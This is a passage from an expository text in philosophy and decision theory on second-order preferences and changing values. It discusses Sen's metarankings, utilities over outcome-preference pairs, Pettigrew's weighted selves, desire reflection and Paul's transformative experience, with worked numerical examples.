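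None of these changes solves another problem. Desirability measures how good it would be to learn something, and if the smoker learned that she already preferred abstaining, she would learn that she had misunderstood herself for years. She hopes instead that her preference will change, so "I will prefer abstaining next year" better describes her wish. That sentence also has positive probability even if she is certain of her current preference. But it leaves out the part of her wish that concerns the present.

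### Sen's rankings of rankings

The economist Amartya Sen came to preferences over preferences by criticizing economists for giving a person one preference ordering and expecting it to show what is good for him, what he thinks he ought to do and what he chooses. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes his remark that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) contrasts two reasons for helping other people. If seeing someone tortured makes you feel sick and you intervene, you act from sympathy, and helping him also makes you feel better. If it does not make you feel worse off, but you intervene because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment. (Sen does not mean restricting one's own later options.) Someone who acts from commitment may choose an option that is worse for her, so a single ranking cannot represent both her welfare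 and her choices. Sen concluded that we need several rankings for each person, and metarankings, which are rankings of these rankings.

He had illustrated the idea in 1974 with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each decide whether to cooperate with the other by staying silent or to defect by confessing. MacIntosh, in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses these utilities, where a higher number means less time in jail:

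| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 1 |
| She defects | 4 | 2 |

Sen considered three ways in which a prisoner might rank the outcomes:

- Self-interested: she ranks them by her own time in jail, so she would rather defect whatever the other does.
- Assurance: she would rather cooperate if the other cooperates, and defect if the other defects.
- Other-regarding: she would rather cooperate whatever the other does.

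If both prisoners act on self-interested rankings, each gets 2. If both act on other-regarding rankings, each gets 3, which is better even by their self-interested rankings. If both act on assurance rankings, they will cooperate as long as each trusts the other to do so. Sen's moral metaranking therefore puts the other-regarding ranking first, assurance second and self-interest last. He pointed out that the prisoners do not need to have the better preferences, as long as they act as if they did.

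A self-interested prisoner would not arrive at this metaranking on her own. If the other prisoner acts on an other-regarding ranking, she gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by acting on a self-interested one. If he acts on a self-interested ranking, she gets 1 by acting on an other-regarding ranking and 2 by acting on a self-interested one. She does better with the self-interested ranking in both cases, so she faces the original dilemma again, with rankings in place of actions.

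This changes if the other prisoner can see what she prefers, and cooperates only with people who are other-regarding. She then gets 3 by becoming other-regarding and 2 by staying as she is. Some philosophers think it is rational to acquire a preference in such a case, because having it would get her what she already wanted. She would want the other-regarding preference only as a means to a shorter prison sentence, whereas Sen ranks it first on moral grounds.

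Metarankings are ordinal. A metaranking can order all 24 possible tie-free rankings of four outcomes, but it does not measure how much better one ranking is than another. Suppose the self-interested prisoner can join one of two programmes. The first is certain to give her the assurance ranking. The second has an even chance of making her other-regarding and otherwise leaves her as she is. If the other-regarding, assurance and self-interested rankings are worth 1, 0.8 and 0, she should join the first programme, which is worth 0.8 against 0.5. If the assurance ranking is worth only 0.3, she should join the second. Sen's metaranking is consistent with both sets of values. It also does not determine how much extra jail time she should accept in exchange for better preferences.

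### A utility for outcomes and preferences together

We can answer such questions with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because it does not restrict what counts as a prize. Let each prize be a pair (x, R), where x is an outcome and R is the preference ranking that the agent has when she gets it. She has to rank all lotteries over these pairs, including pairs in which she gets something she does not want. If her ranking satisfies ordering, continuity and independence, there is a utility function U(x, R), unique up to scale and zero point, such that she ranks lotteries by

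Σ p(x, R)U(x, R)

where p(x, R) is the probability of each pair.

We can use gambles to find these utilities for the smoker, as Houlding did for possible tastes. The smoker's best pair, abstaining while preferring to abstain, gets 1, and her worst, abstaining while preferring to smoke, gets 0. Suppose we then find from the gambles a utility of 0.5 for smoking while preferring to smoke, and 0.25 for smoking while preferring to abstain.

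Independence then lets us replace any pair with the lottery that she finds equally good. Suppose a course of therapy has a 60% chance of giving her the best pair and otherwise leaves her smoking and preferring to smoke. If we replace the second pair with its lottery, the therapy gives her the best pair with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and the worst with probability 0.2. The therapy's expected utility is therefore 0.8, so she prefers it to carrying on as she is, which has a utility of 0.5.

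A stricter clinic takes her cigarettes away whether or not it cures the craving. A cure has utility 1 and an unsuccessful treatment has utility 0, so if the clinic succeeds with probability t, its expected utility is t. She should enter it only if t is above 0.5. She could not derive this threshold from an ordinal metaranking.

We can now also measure the value of a whole preference ranking, by averaging over what it would lead her to do:

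W(R) = Σ P(x|R)U(x, R)

If she has a 95% chance of acting on her preference, preferring to abstain is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.9625 and preferring to smoke is worth 0.475. These are Jeffrey's values of 7.7 and 3.8 on a different scale. W is a cardinal metaranking, but it depends on her circumstances as well as on U. For example, if all cigarettes disappeared, preferring to abstain would be worth 1 and preferring to smoke would be worth 0.

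Sen's metaranking does not depend on outcomes in this way. We get something similar from U if it is a sum, a(x) + b(R), so that a better preference adds the same amount whatever the outcome. The three conditions do not guarantee this. A person must also be indifferent between any two lotteries that match in the probability of each outcome and in the probability of each preference. The smoker does not meet this condition. An even chance of either of the two pairs in which she does what she prefers is worth 0.75 to her, while an even chance of either of the other two is worth 0.125. She cares whether her action matches her preference, so if she is going to smoke, she would rather have the preference for smoking.

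If R is her current ranking, U(x, R) should order the outcomes in the same way as R, but this need not hold for other rankings. For example, someone who disapproves of gambling might think that even if she came to prefer it, it would still be better for her not to gamble. U represents her present judgement of lives with other preferences, so U may change when her preferences do.

Most of the comparisons that determine U are hypothetical, as in Houlding's method, but the smoker can make a few real choices of this kind, such as whether to enter the clinic.

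### How much is a preference worth?

Ji describes another measure, which the philosopher Sören Halldén proposed in 1980. Suppose someone likes orange juice best, then grape juice, then water, then gasoline. She needs brain surgery that will leave her indifferent either between the two juices or between water and gasoline. Presumably she would want to keep preferring water to gasoline, because she has much more to lose from being indifferent between those two.

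Halldén therefore measured the value of a preference by the difference in utility between the two options. If orange juice is worth 10, grape juice 9, water 7 and gasoline −100, preferring water to gasoline is worth 107 and preferring orange juice to grape juice is worth 1. We can check which difference is larger by offering her a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives water or grape juice and is worth 8, and the second gives orange juice or gasoline and is worth −45. She prefers the first toss exactly when the difference between water and gasoline is larger than the difference between the juices.

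Ji objects that Halldén takes the agent's own preferences to be ideal already, so the measure does not apply to someone who wishes hers were different. In Ji's model, v is the utility function that the agent thinks she ought to have, and r(A) is an option on menu A against which she judges her choice. Choosing x from A is worth

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

Suppose an alcoholic's ideal ranking gives coffee 3 and beer 1. If she judges herself against beer, choosing coffee is worth 2 and choosing beer 0, so she can feel proud but not guilty. If she judges herself against coffee, choosing coffee is worth 0 and choosing beer −2, so she can feel guilty but not proud. Choosing either drink is worth 0 when it is the only one available, since she has given nothing up.

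As long as the menu stays the same, v(r(A)) is a constant, so she ranks her choices exactly as she would if she had an ordinary preference for coffee. Ji thinks this is why earlier discussions, which often considered a single choice between smoking and abstaining, led to scepticism about second-order preferences. The difference appears when the menu changes. Suppose a man is dividing money between himself and a stranger. He expects to be selfish but admires fairness, and he gives the selfish division an ideal value of 1 and the fair division 5. If he judges himself against what he expects to do, choosing the fair division is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Now we add a third division that is better for both people and has an ideal value of 6. Although it is the best outcome on the menu, choosing it is worth 6 − 6 = 0, because he expects to choose it and cannot take pride in such an obvious choice.

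### Preferences that depend on other people's preferences

In game theory, a player often needs to know what the others prefer before she can rank her own options. Di Tillio (2004), in *Subjective Expected Utility in Games*, uses a small "Quality Game" as motivation. We can read it as a game between a buyer and a seller, where the first number in each cell is the buyer's utility and the second is the seller's:

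| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 3, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Don't buy | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |

This seller prefers low quality whether or not the buyer buys, so a buyer who knows his preferences will not buy. If she thinks there is a probability q that he always prefers high quality instead, buying is worth 3q to her, and she should buy if q is above 1/3. A seller who would make high-quality products only when he expects a sale also has to consider what the buyer prefers, which depends on what she thinks he prefers, and so on.

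Epstein and Wang (1996), in *"Beliefs about Beliefs" without Probabilities*, describe this regress as a sequence of larger and larger sets of states. The buyer is uncertain about some basic facts and about how the seller ranks acts whose outcomes depend on those facts, so a fuller set of states must include his possible rankings. But he is also uncertain about her rankings, and she does not know how he ranks acts that depend on them. The sets grow quickly. With two basic states and two outcomes there are four acts, which a player can rank in 75 ways if we allow ties. There are then 150 states that specify both the basic facts and the other player's ranking, and 2¹⁵⁰ acts on these states to rank at the next level.

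Game theorists had already solved the problem for players with probabilities, using hierarchies of beliefs about beliefs. Epstein and Wang wanted a solution that did not assume expected utility, partly so that it would cover people who avoid unknown chances in Ellsberg's urn. They call a full description of a player her type. To end the regress, they need sets of types that satisfy

T₁ ≅ 𝒫(Ω × T₂) and T₂ ≅ 𝒫(Ω × T₁)

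Here Ω is the set of basic facts, 𝒫 is the set of admissible preferences over acts on the states in brackets, and ≅ means that the two sides match one to one. Each type of buyer is a ranking of acts whose outcomes depend on the basic facts and the seller's type, and likewise for each type of seller, with the roles swapped. No further level is needed, because the seller's type already includes all his preferences. Epstein and Wang prove that such sets exist if the preferences meet regularity conditions much weaker than Savage's axioms.

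*Subjective expected utility in games* (Di Tillio, 2008) gives a construction that is easier to follow. It has finitely many basic states and outcomes, and assumes little more than that preferences are transitive. A hierarchy contains one ranking of acts for each level. These rankings must be coherent, meaning that any two of them order the acts they both cover in the same way. Each act depends on only finitely many levels, so we can compare two acts by finding a level that includes everything they depend on and using its ranking. Coherence ensures that every higher level ranks them the same way. An infinite hierarchy therefore determines a single ranking of all these acts.

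The restriction to such acts also keeps the construction from growing without end. A set with more than one member has fewer members than there are rankings of all the functions on it, so the members and the rankings cannot be paired one to one. Di Tillio's hierarchies can be paired with rankings because the rankings cover only countably many acts. If all the players satisfy Savage's axioms, and this is common belief among them, each hierarchy also determines the player's utility function and her beliefs of every order.

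These hierarchies do not represent wishes like the smoker's. A buyer may prefer a bet that pays if the seller likes high quality to a bet that pays if he does not. But this only shows that she thinks he probably likes high quality, because in Savage's framework only prizes have value, not states. For convenience, Di Tillio includes a player's own preferences among the things she may be uncertain about. A smoker could therefore bet on her own preference, but her bets would not show which preference she would like to have. If she were certain of her preference, she would be indifferent between all bets whose prizes differ only if she is wrong about it.

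### Do second-order preferences have authority?

Suppose the smoker has a cigarette in front of her and prefers to smoke it, but wishes she did not prefer to. One view is that she should abstain because higher-order preferences override lower ones. The philosopher Alfred Mele raised the possibility of a decision theory that works this way. A weaker view is that a second-order preference adds weight to the first-order preference it favours, so it could tip a close decision.

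The philosopher Donald Bruckner rejected both views in 2011. In one of his examples, Kara would prefer to prefer spending now to saving now. If she in fact prefers to save, it is hard to see why this wish should make her spend. In Bruckner's view, second-order preferences matter only for evaluating actions that help to change or maintain first-order preferences, so the smoker's wish gives her a reason to enter a clinic but not to refuse tonight's cigarette. He would include the wish in the same preference ordering as her other wants, without giving it a higher rank.

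The utility function U(x, R) implies the same choices without a special rule. If tonight's choice will not affect her preference, smoking has a utility of 0.5 and abstaining has a utility of 0, so she should smoke. The higher utilities of a life without the craving matter only if one of her options might lead to such a life.

But many ordinary actions also strengthen or weaken a taste. Suppose abstaining tonight gives her some chance of losing her craving, and she cares about the next hundred evenings. Losing the craving would raise her utility from 0.5 to 1 on each of those evenings, for a total gain of 50. Abstaining tonight lowers her utility by 0.5, so a chance of just over 1% is enough to justify it. Bruckner's restriction may therefore exclude less than it seems to, at least for habits.

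The philosopher Gary Watson had raised a more general objection to Frankfurt's account in 1975. He argued that a second-order volition is just another desire, so adding it to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel gave a case in which the second-order desire should be given up. A man wants a Porsche and also wants to be rid of such desires, but decides that the second desire is spoiling his fun and that he should get rid of it instead.

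We could appeal to a third-order preference to decide between them, but then we might need a fourth. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify decisively with one of their desires, and that this settles the matter at every higher level. Watson objected that this is arbitrary unless we can explain why the person's identification carries more authority than another desire would. He thought we should look to what a person values, which may differ from what they desire at any level.

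Bruckner also distinguishes a mere second-order preference from a considered judgement about one's own preferences. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, for example, holds that preferences give us reasons only if we endorse them on reflection. Second-order preferences more plausibly have authority when they result from such reflection, but the authority then comes from the reflection, so a passing wish to like opera would have no more authority than a passing wish for ice cream.

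A person can exercise self-control without a second-order preference overriding a first-order one. Ji reports Mele's example of a person who resists a piece of cake. She may want to lose weight more than she wants the cake. Both desires are first-order, and she may have no opinion about whether she should like cake.

Second-order preferences may deserve more weight when we judge a change of preference than when we judge a single choice. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* connects them with whether a person identifies with the way experience has changed her preferences. Stigler and Becker's opera-goer and heroin addict both want more of something because they have consumed it before. If the opera-goer is glad of the change and the addict is not, we have a reason to treat the two cases differently, even though Stigler and Becker explained both with the same model.

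This test is less helpful when the experience that changes someone's preferences also changes which preferences she approves of. A recruit to a cult may be as glad of her new preferences as the opera-goer is of hers, although they would have horrified her a year earlier. Her second-order preferences have changed along with her first-order ones. If we go by her earlier second-order preferences, we would also have to go by those of a teenager who swears that she will never become the sort of person who likes opera.

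## Whether one utility function can replace preferences over preferences

When experience changes which preferences someone approves of, as it does for the recruit to the cult, we have to ask whose approval should count. Most constructions avoid this question because their agents cannot disapprove of the preferences they will have later. The table compares the main constructions. Where utilities are unique, they are unique only up to scale and zero point.

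| Construction | What stays fixed | What varies | What she ranks | Decisive axiom | What is unique | Can she disapprove of a later preference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage, with Bayesian updating | Utilities of outcomes | Probabilities | Acts | Sure-thing principle | Probabilities and utilities | No |
| Bradley's generalized conditioning | Preferences within each member of a partition | Probabilities and desirabilities of the members | Propositions | Impartiality | Probabilities and desirabilities, if desirability is unbounded | Only if she also ranks propositions about her preferences |
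| Cruz Sanchez's levels | Order of sure outcomes | Probabilities and attitude to risk | Acts | Separability | Probabilities and utilities on each level | No |
| Dietrich's changing awareness | Relative probabilities and utilities of old possibilities | Possibilities she conceives of | Acts | Old tastes and beliefs carry over | Probabilities and utilities in each context | No, since she cannot foresee it |
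| Dekel and colleagues' menus | Present ranking of menus | Later taste | Menus of lotteries | Independence for menus | Set of later tastes, but not their probabilities | Only if extra options can hurt her |
| Frick and colleagues' evolving utility | How her tastes evolve | Current utility | Lotteries over consumption and later menus | History independence | Discount factor, if she is only learning | No |
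| Houlding's adaptive utility | Her true utility function | Beliefs about it | Gambles over outcomes and states of mind | Independence | Utilities in all states of mind, on one scale | No |
| Blume, Easley and Halpern's programs | Comparisons already made | Gaps in her ranking | Programs | Cancellation | Very little | No |
| Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation | Commitment and temptation utilities | The menu | Menus of lotteries | Set Betweenness | Both utilities, in one unit if she sometimes resists | She can pay to avoid a temptation |
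| Utility of outcomes and preferences together | U(x, R) | Outcome x and preference R | Lotteries over pairs | Independence | U | Yes |

Someone who is only learning has no reason to disapprove of her later preferences, because they will be better informed than her present ones. The agent in Frick and colleagues' model may expect her tastes to change, but she values next month's menu by next month's tastes. To disapprove of those tastes, she needs a standard other than the tastes themselves. Only the last construction gives the preference itself a value, separate from what it leads her to do.

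### One utility behind every change

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2017) asks which values someone should use to make a decision if her values will change. His main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, so conservation work would suit her and police work would be frustrating. But people tend to adopt values that fit their jobs. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity much more, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her now.

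Pettigrew first considers the view that people's values never really change. Suppose someone likes lemon sorbet best on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream best on Fridays. If a friend offers on Monday to bring him one on Friday, he should ask for the chocolate. He wants pleasure from food all week, and only the flavour that provides it changes. In the 2018 draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew notes that this view is similar to Stigler and Becker's idea of stable tastes.

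It is harder to identify something that Aneri values throughout. Pettigrew's best suggestion is that she always values getting what she prefers at the time. We could then value each career by adding up how well each moment satisfies the preferences she has at that moment.

He has two objections to this method. First, it gives Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel, no reason to write it, although doing so would be perfectly rational. While she writes, she will want to have finished a novel but will see little value in a half-written one. Once it is finished, she will no longer care about having written it, so she never has what she wants at the time she wants it. Second, the method makes it too easy to abandon one's values. By this method, Aneri should join the police however much that would change her, as long as she would be slightly more satisfied as a police officer.

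We could avoid the problem with Chinara by asking at each moment how much she values her whole life, and adding up the answers. Pettigrew accepts this version, but points out that it is a special case of his own proposal, in which every moment gets equal weight.

### A utility over utilities

Another person would rather stay childless than adopt, but wishes he preferred being a parent. On the view that Pettigrew associates with the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, he should follow his second-order utilities, which measure how much he values having each set of first-order utilities. So he should adopt if that would make him prefer being a parent.

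In one version, he averages the first-order utility functions he could have, weighting each by its second-order utility. This makes his choice depend on where the second-order utility scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. If the childless outlook has a second-order utility of 1 and the parental outlook has 2, the parental outlook counts twice as much. Adding 10 to both doesn't change his second-order preferences, but the weights become 11 and 12, so the outlooks count almost equally.

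Pettigrew's own objections apply even if we solve this problem. Someone may approve of being childless now and approve of being a parent once she has a child, so her second-order utilities, and perhaps her third-order ones, change along with her first-order ones. Pettigrew, like Watson, sees no reason why second-order utilities should take priority. Reflection may help her notice, for example, that her preferences are cyclical. But if her values are already rational, it is unclear whether we should use her old values or her new ones to judge if reflection has improved them.

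### An objective utility

Pettigrew also considers the view that people's values are their opinions about what is objectively good. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood defends a similar view. Suppose Effie's pension scheme offers her a cruise when she is seventy, and she thinks two candidates for the objective utility function are equally likely to be correct. Staying at home is worth 5 on both, and the cruise is worth 9 on one and 1 on the other, so she now values the cruise at 5.

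By seventy, she is equally likely to love cruises or loathe them. If she loves them, she will give the favourable candidate a probability of 0.9 and value the cruise at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. If she loathes them, she will give that candidate a probability of 0.1 and value the cruise at 1.8. The two values average 5, so she does not have to choose between her present values and her expected later ones.

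Pettigrew proves that this holds whenever her present probabilities are the average of those she expects to have later, and the state of the world is independent of which utility function is objective. But in one example, Erik can buy a trip to a theme park for when he is ninety. He would love it now but knows he will not enjoy it then. If his values are opinions about what is good, he knows exactly how these opinions will change, so he should have changed them already. He could refuse to defer to his later opinions on the grounds that they will be irrational, but then he should buy the trip. Pettigrew finds both conclusions implausible.

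An objectivist could reply that the same evidence permits several reasonable opinions about what is good, and that Erik will move from one to another. Erik would then be rational throughout, but he would still have to decide which opinion to act on.

A defender of this view also has to answer Lewis's argument against treating desires as beliefs. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) explores the possibility that how good something is depends partly on the agent's state of mind. That might answer Lewis, but it would not help Erik, because his two states of mind could then have different standards of goodness.

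### A weighted average of past, present and future

Pettigrew proposes that we treat a person as a group of selves with different values. In a later blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes himself as "a corporate entity, a collective" of such selves.

Pettigrew first asks whether we could combine the selves' preference rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings always meets three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, no individual dictates the result, and the group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two. Pettigrew would give up the last condition, because the options that someone ranks between A and B are some evidence of how strongly she prefers A to B, though poor evidence. Someone may rank five careers and care only about getting the first, while someone else with the same ranking would be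 almost equally happy in any of them.

He therefore combines utilities. He does not average probabilities, because he thinks a rational person's present probabilities already are an average of the ones she expects to have later. He sees no such requirement for utilities. The value of an option a is

V(a) = Σₛ P(s|a) Σᵢ αᵢUᵢ(a, s)

Here P(s|a) is her present probability for state s if she chooses a, Uᵢ(a, s) is how much she values the result at time i, and αᵢ is the weight of her values at that time. The weights add up to one and may differ from state to state. Each state specifies her utilities at every time as well as what happens in the world.

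Aneri's utilities are as follows:

| | Value now | Value later, if she has chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 |

Let α be the weight of her present values, and ignore her past. Joining the police is worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation is worth 5, so she should join the police if α is less than 5/7. As a police officer, she would value conservation at only 1, but this doesn't matter because we evaluate each career using the values she would have in it.

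Counting her past values can change the result. Suppose they were the same as her present ones. With equal weights for past, present and future, joining the police is worth 16/3, or about 5.3, so she should join. If past and present each count twice as much as the future, joining is worth 22/5, or 4.4, so she should choose conservation.

### Weights and a common scale

Pettigrew's weights allow a compromise between following one's present values rigidly and abandoning them for whichever values would be easiest to satisfy. According to Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to values that are more similar to one's present ones. He also thinks past values should count if one now benefits from sacrifices one's past self made. But he considers such weights reasonable rather than rationally required. If Aneri gives her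 values as a police officer a weight of 0.2 because they are so unlike her present ones, police work is worth 4.4, and she should choose conservation. With a weight of 0.4, police work is worth 5.8, and she should choose it instead. His theory may therefore permit either career.

The weights mean little unless we measure all of her utilities on a common scale. If we halved the police officer's utilities, police work would be worth 5 to her instead of 10, and Aneri should then choose conservation whenever her present values have any weight. Unlike in adaptive utility, the zero point matters too, because Aneri's choice affects which values she will have. Adding 10 to all of the police officer's utilities would make only police work look better.

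Pettigrew considers several ways to find a common scale:

- We could give everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and best outcome 1. But then someone who imagined ever more horrible tortures would raise the utility of his lemon ice cream.
- Aneri could imagine being each of her selves and compare their situations, as the economist John Harsanyi suggested for comparisons between people. This is hardest when her values would change most.
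- The philosopher Jacob Ross's work on moral uncertainty suggests looking for two outcomes that she would value equally before and after the change. She may think that chocolate and vanilla ice cream are such outcomes, but their value as outcomes includes the rest of the life in which she eats them. As a police officer, she would be certain that this was a police officer's life, which she would value more than she does now. Only the difference between chocolate and vanilla stays the same, and this fixes the unit but not the zero point.

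His own solution is for Aneri to compare a change in value over time with the difference in value between two outcomes now. She now values conservation at 5 and police work at 3, a difference of 2. If she judges that the value of police work will rise by three and a half times this difference, it will be 3 + 7 = 10. If she also judges that the value of conservation will fall by twice the difference, it will be 5 − 4 = 1. These two judgements determine the whole scale. They are less demanding than imagining a future life in full, but she still has to know how strongly she will want things after her values have changed.

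### What an agent would pay to prevent a change

We can see how these views differ by asking how much of her present utility someone would give up to prevent a change in her preferences.

Clara expects only to receive free information. By Good's theorem, this cannot lower her expected utility, so she would pay nothing to prevent it.

Dina values B at 6 and A at 2, and foresees that a pill will make her choose A, so she would pay up to 4 to avoid the pill. Like the voucher holder, she doesn't need a second-order preference to want to avoid it.

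Maya values A and B as Dina does, but she also assigns a value of 5 to wanting A. With the pill she gets 2 + 5 = 7, and without it she gets 6. So she takes the pill, and would accept a loss of up to 1 to get it.

Maya's choice does not prove that she values wanting A, because Pettigrew's theory can lead to the same choice. Suppose Nora values A and B as Dina does now, but knows that after taking the pill she will value A at 10 and B at 0. If she gives her later values a weight of 5/8, the pill is worth 3/8 × 2 + 5/8 × 10 = 7 to her as well. To distinguish Nora from Maya, we can offer them the pill together with a guarantee that they will get B anyway:

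| | No pill, gets B | Pill, chooses A | Pill, gets B anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Maya | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Nora | 6 | 7 | 2.25 |

Maya accepts the offer, because she gets B and the preference she would like to have. Nora refuses it, because she would be left with something she no longer wanted. Dina does not mind either way. The value of 11 for Maya assumes that wanting A is worth 5 to her even if she doesn't get A. If wanting A without getting it would frustrate her enough, she might refuse too.

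### Desire reflection

Arntzenius (2007) argues in *No Regrets* that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. His principle of desire reflection makes the averaging condition a requirement of rationality, so her present desires must agree with the desires she expects to have later.

Clara meets this requirement and Dina does not, since Dina prefers B now and knows that she will prefer A. Desire reflection still allows some changes of taste. In the published version of *No Regrets* (2008), Arntzenius explains that someone may prefer the taste of bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. But she violates the principle if she wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch. She can therefore foresee changes in what she enjoys, but she can foresee a change in how she values a particular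 future lunch only if the change comes from learning.

This seems right for lunch. But Dina is not irrational for foreseeing the effects of a pill, and it would be strange to require her to want A now just because the pill will make her want it. Pettigrew likewise thinks that Aneri and Erik can be rational even though they foresee that their values will change.

We could restrict the principle to changes that result from rational learning. This version resembles the averaging condition for a Bayesian with fixed tastes, and *Desire Reflection* sketches a proof that it follows from the corresponding principle for beliefs. The restricted principle is plausible, but it no longer applies to Dina, and we cannot use it to decide what to do about a foreseen change of taste.

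Arntzenius uses desire reflection mainly to argue against evidential decision theory, which values an act by what it is evidence for, as Jeffrey's theory does. He claims that evidential decision theory violates desire reflection, and that standard causal decision theory, which considers only what an act would bring about, does not. *Desire Reflection* describes the first claim as surprising, given the proof.

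In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce thinks an agent can rationally choose an act that she knows she will regret. For example, suppose she must choose one of two boxes, and someone good at predicting her choices has put a prize in the one he expects her not to choose. As soon as she chooses a box, she will wish she had chosen the other. A rule against foreseen regret would therefore forbid both choices.

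Changing values can cause the same problem without a predictor. Pettigrew's Cheragh could write a novel that meets her present literary standards, but writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she had not written it. If she did not write it, her standards would stay the same and she would wish she had.

It can also be a mistake to make a choice because one expects to approve of it later. Deborah, another of Pettigrew's characters, has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer around the age of forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not exchange him for any other. That expected love is a poor reason not to wait, and she could expect to love a child conceived later just as much.

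### Preferences as part of the outcome

We can represent Maya's second-order preference without a second utility function. The function U(x, R) from the last section assigns a utility to each pair of an outcome x and a preference R. Getting B while preferring B has a utility of 6, getting A while preferring A has 7, and getting B while preferring A has 11. If her ranking of lotteries over these pairs satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, U represents what she would give up for a better preference.

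But we can represent Nora in the same way, with utilities of 6, 7 and 2.25. She doesn't care about wanting A for its own sake, and takes the pill only because she gives weight to what she will want later. U represents her choices among combinations of outcome and preference, but not her reasons for them.

A more serious worry is that almost any behaviour may fit such a function. The stamp collector pays thirty cents to exchange stamp A for two others in turn and then get it back. We could say that her preferences changed along the way, and that she values having stamp A with her new preferences more than having it with her old ones. If the difference is worth more than thirty cents to her, she has maximized expected utility. We could explain any other sequence of exchanges in the same way if we may choose the preferences and their values after seeing the exchanges.

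Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions rule out some rankings, but they restrict behaviour only if the same prize appears in several choices. If every choice leads to a new combination of outcome and preference, the conditions don't restrict behaviour at all. Many of these combinations, like Houlding's gambles, are also impossible to offer.

To avoid this problem, we can limit what U may depend on before we look at the choices we want to explain. We could determine someone's preference from her other choices or from what she tells us, and require U to stay the same from one decision to the next. Or we could assume that a preference adds the same value whatever she gets. We can then predict from Maya's value of 5 for wanting A that she will take the pill even if she is sure to get B. If she refuses, the assumption is false. Assumptions like this will be wrong for some people, such as the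 smoker, who cares whether her preference matches what she does.

Three features of second-order preferences are still hard to represent in this way:

- On the view that second-order preferences override first-order ones, even a tiny chance of a better preference should outweigh any gain in outcomes. This violates continuity, so no single real-valued utility function fits it, although a lexicographic rule would.
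- If R were someone's entire ranking, it would have to rank pairs that themselves contain entire rankings. As we saw with Di Tillio's players, there are always more rankings of a set than members of the set, so the pairs cannot include every such ranking. We can avoid this by letting R rank only ordinary outcomes, but then we leave out her third-order preferences.
- U can change, as it did for the recruit to the cult. Her old and new functions each represent what she approves of at the time, but neither settles which she should use.

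The last of these is Pettigrew's objection to utilities over utilities. U(x, R) can replace second-order preferences when we describe what someone would choose at a given time. But if her second-order preferences will also change, we need a further principle, such as Pettigrew's weights, to decide between her present and later utility functions.

### Preferences that cannot be judged in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people sometimes cannot know the utilities they need. Some experiences teach us things we could not have learned any other way. In Frank Jackson's example, Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and cannot know what it is like to see red until she leaves. Similarly, some people cannot know what it is like to be a parent until they become one, so they do not know how much they would value it and cannot calculate the expected utility of trying to adopt.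 Becoming a parent may be transformative in a second way, by changing their values.

As Pettigrew explains, the objection affects only someone who tries to decide by calculating expected utility from her beliefs and values. On Savage's view, utilities merely summarize preferences, so she needs only a preference to decide. Even if her utilities do explain her preferences, she could happen to choose the best option without knowing them.

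Pettigrew replies that she can treat her own utilities as something she is uncertain about, as in adaptive utility. In his example, 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. If she thinks she is equally likely to resemble any of them, and is sure that she can adopt, the expected utility is

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If staying childless is worth 0 to her, she should not apply, even though 70% of parents value the experience positively. The calculation assumes we can measure all the parents' utilities on her scale.

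Paul objects that someone who relied on such statistics would not be choosing authentically, because she would be leaving the decision to "Big Data" instead of making it from her own point of view. Pettigrew answers that the person uses the statistics only as evidence of what she herself would value, which is different from adopting the majority's opinion on a moral question. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects instead that rational decisions require probabilities that amount to knowledge, which she thinks statistics about other parents do not provide.

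Pettigrew's reply seems right about uncertainty. If someone has to choose a medical treatment she has never had, it would be odd for her to ignore how other patients found it. But a prospective parent cannot learn from statistics how much to care about values she does not yet have. If she hates the idea of parenthood now and is certain that she would love it later, she knows both utilities but still has to choose how to weight them.

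In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul suggests that the prospective parent could instead ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become. We can include the value of this discovery in U. If it is worth 2 to her whatever she finds, adopting is worth −0.8 + 2 = 1.2, and she should apply. She would then have a reason to acquire new preferences without knowing what they will be.
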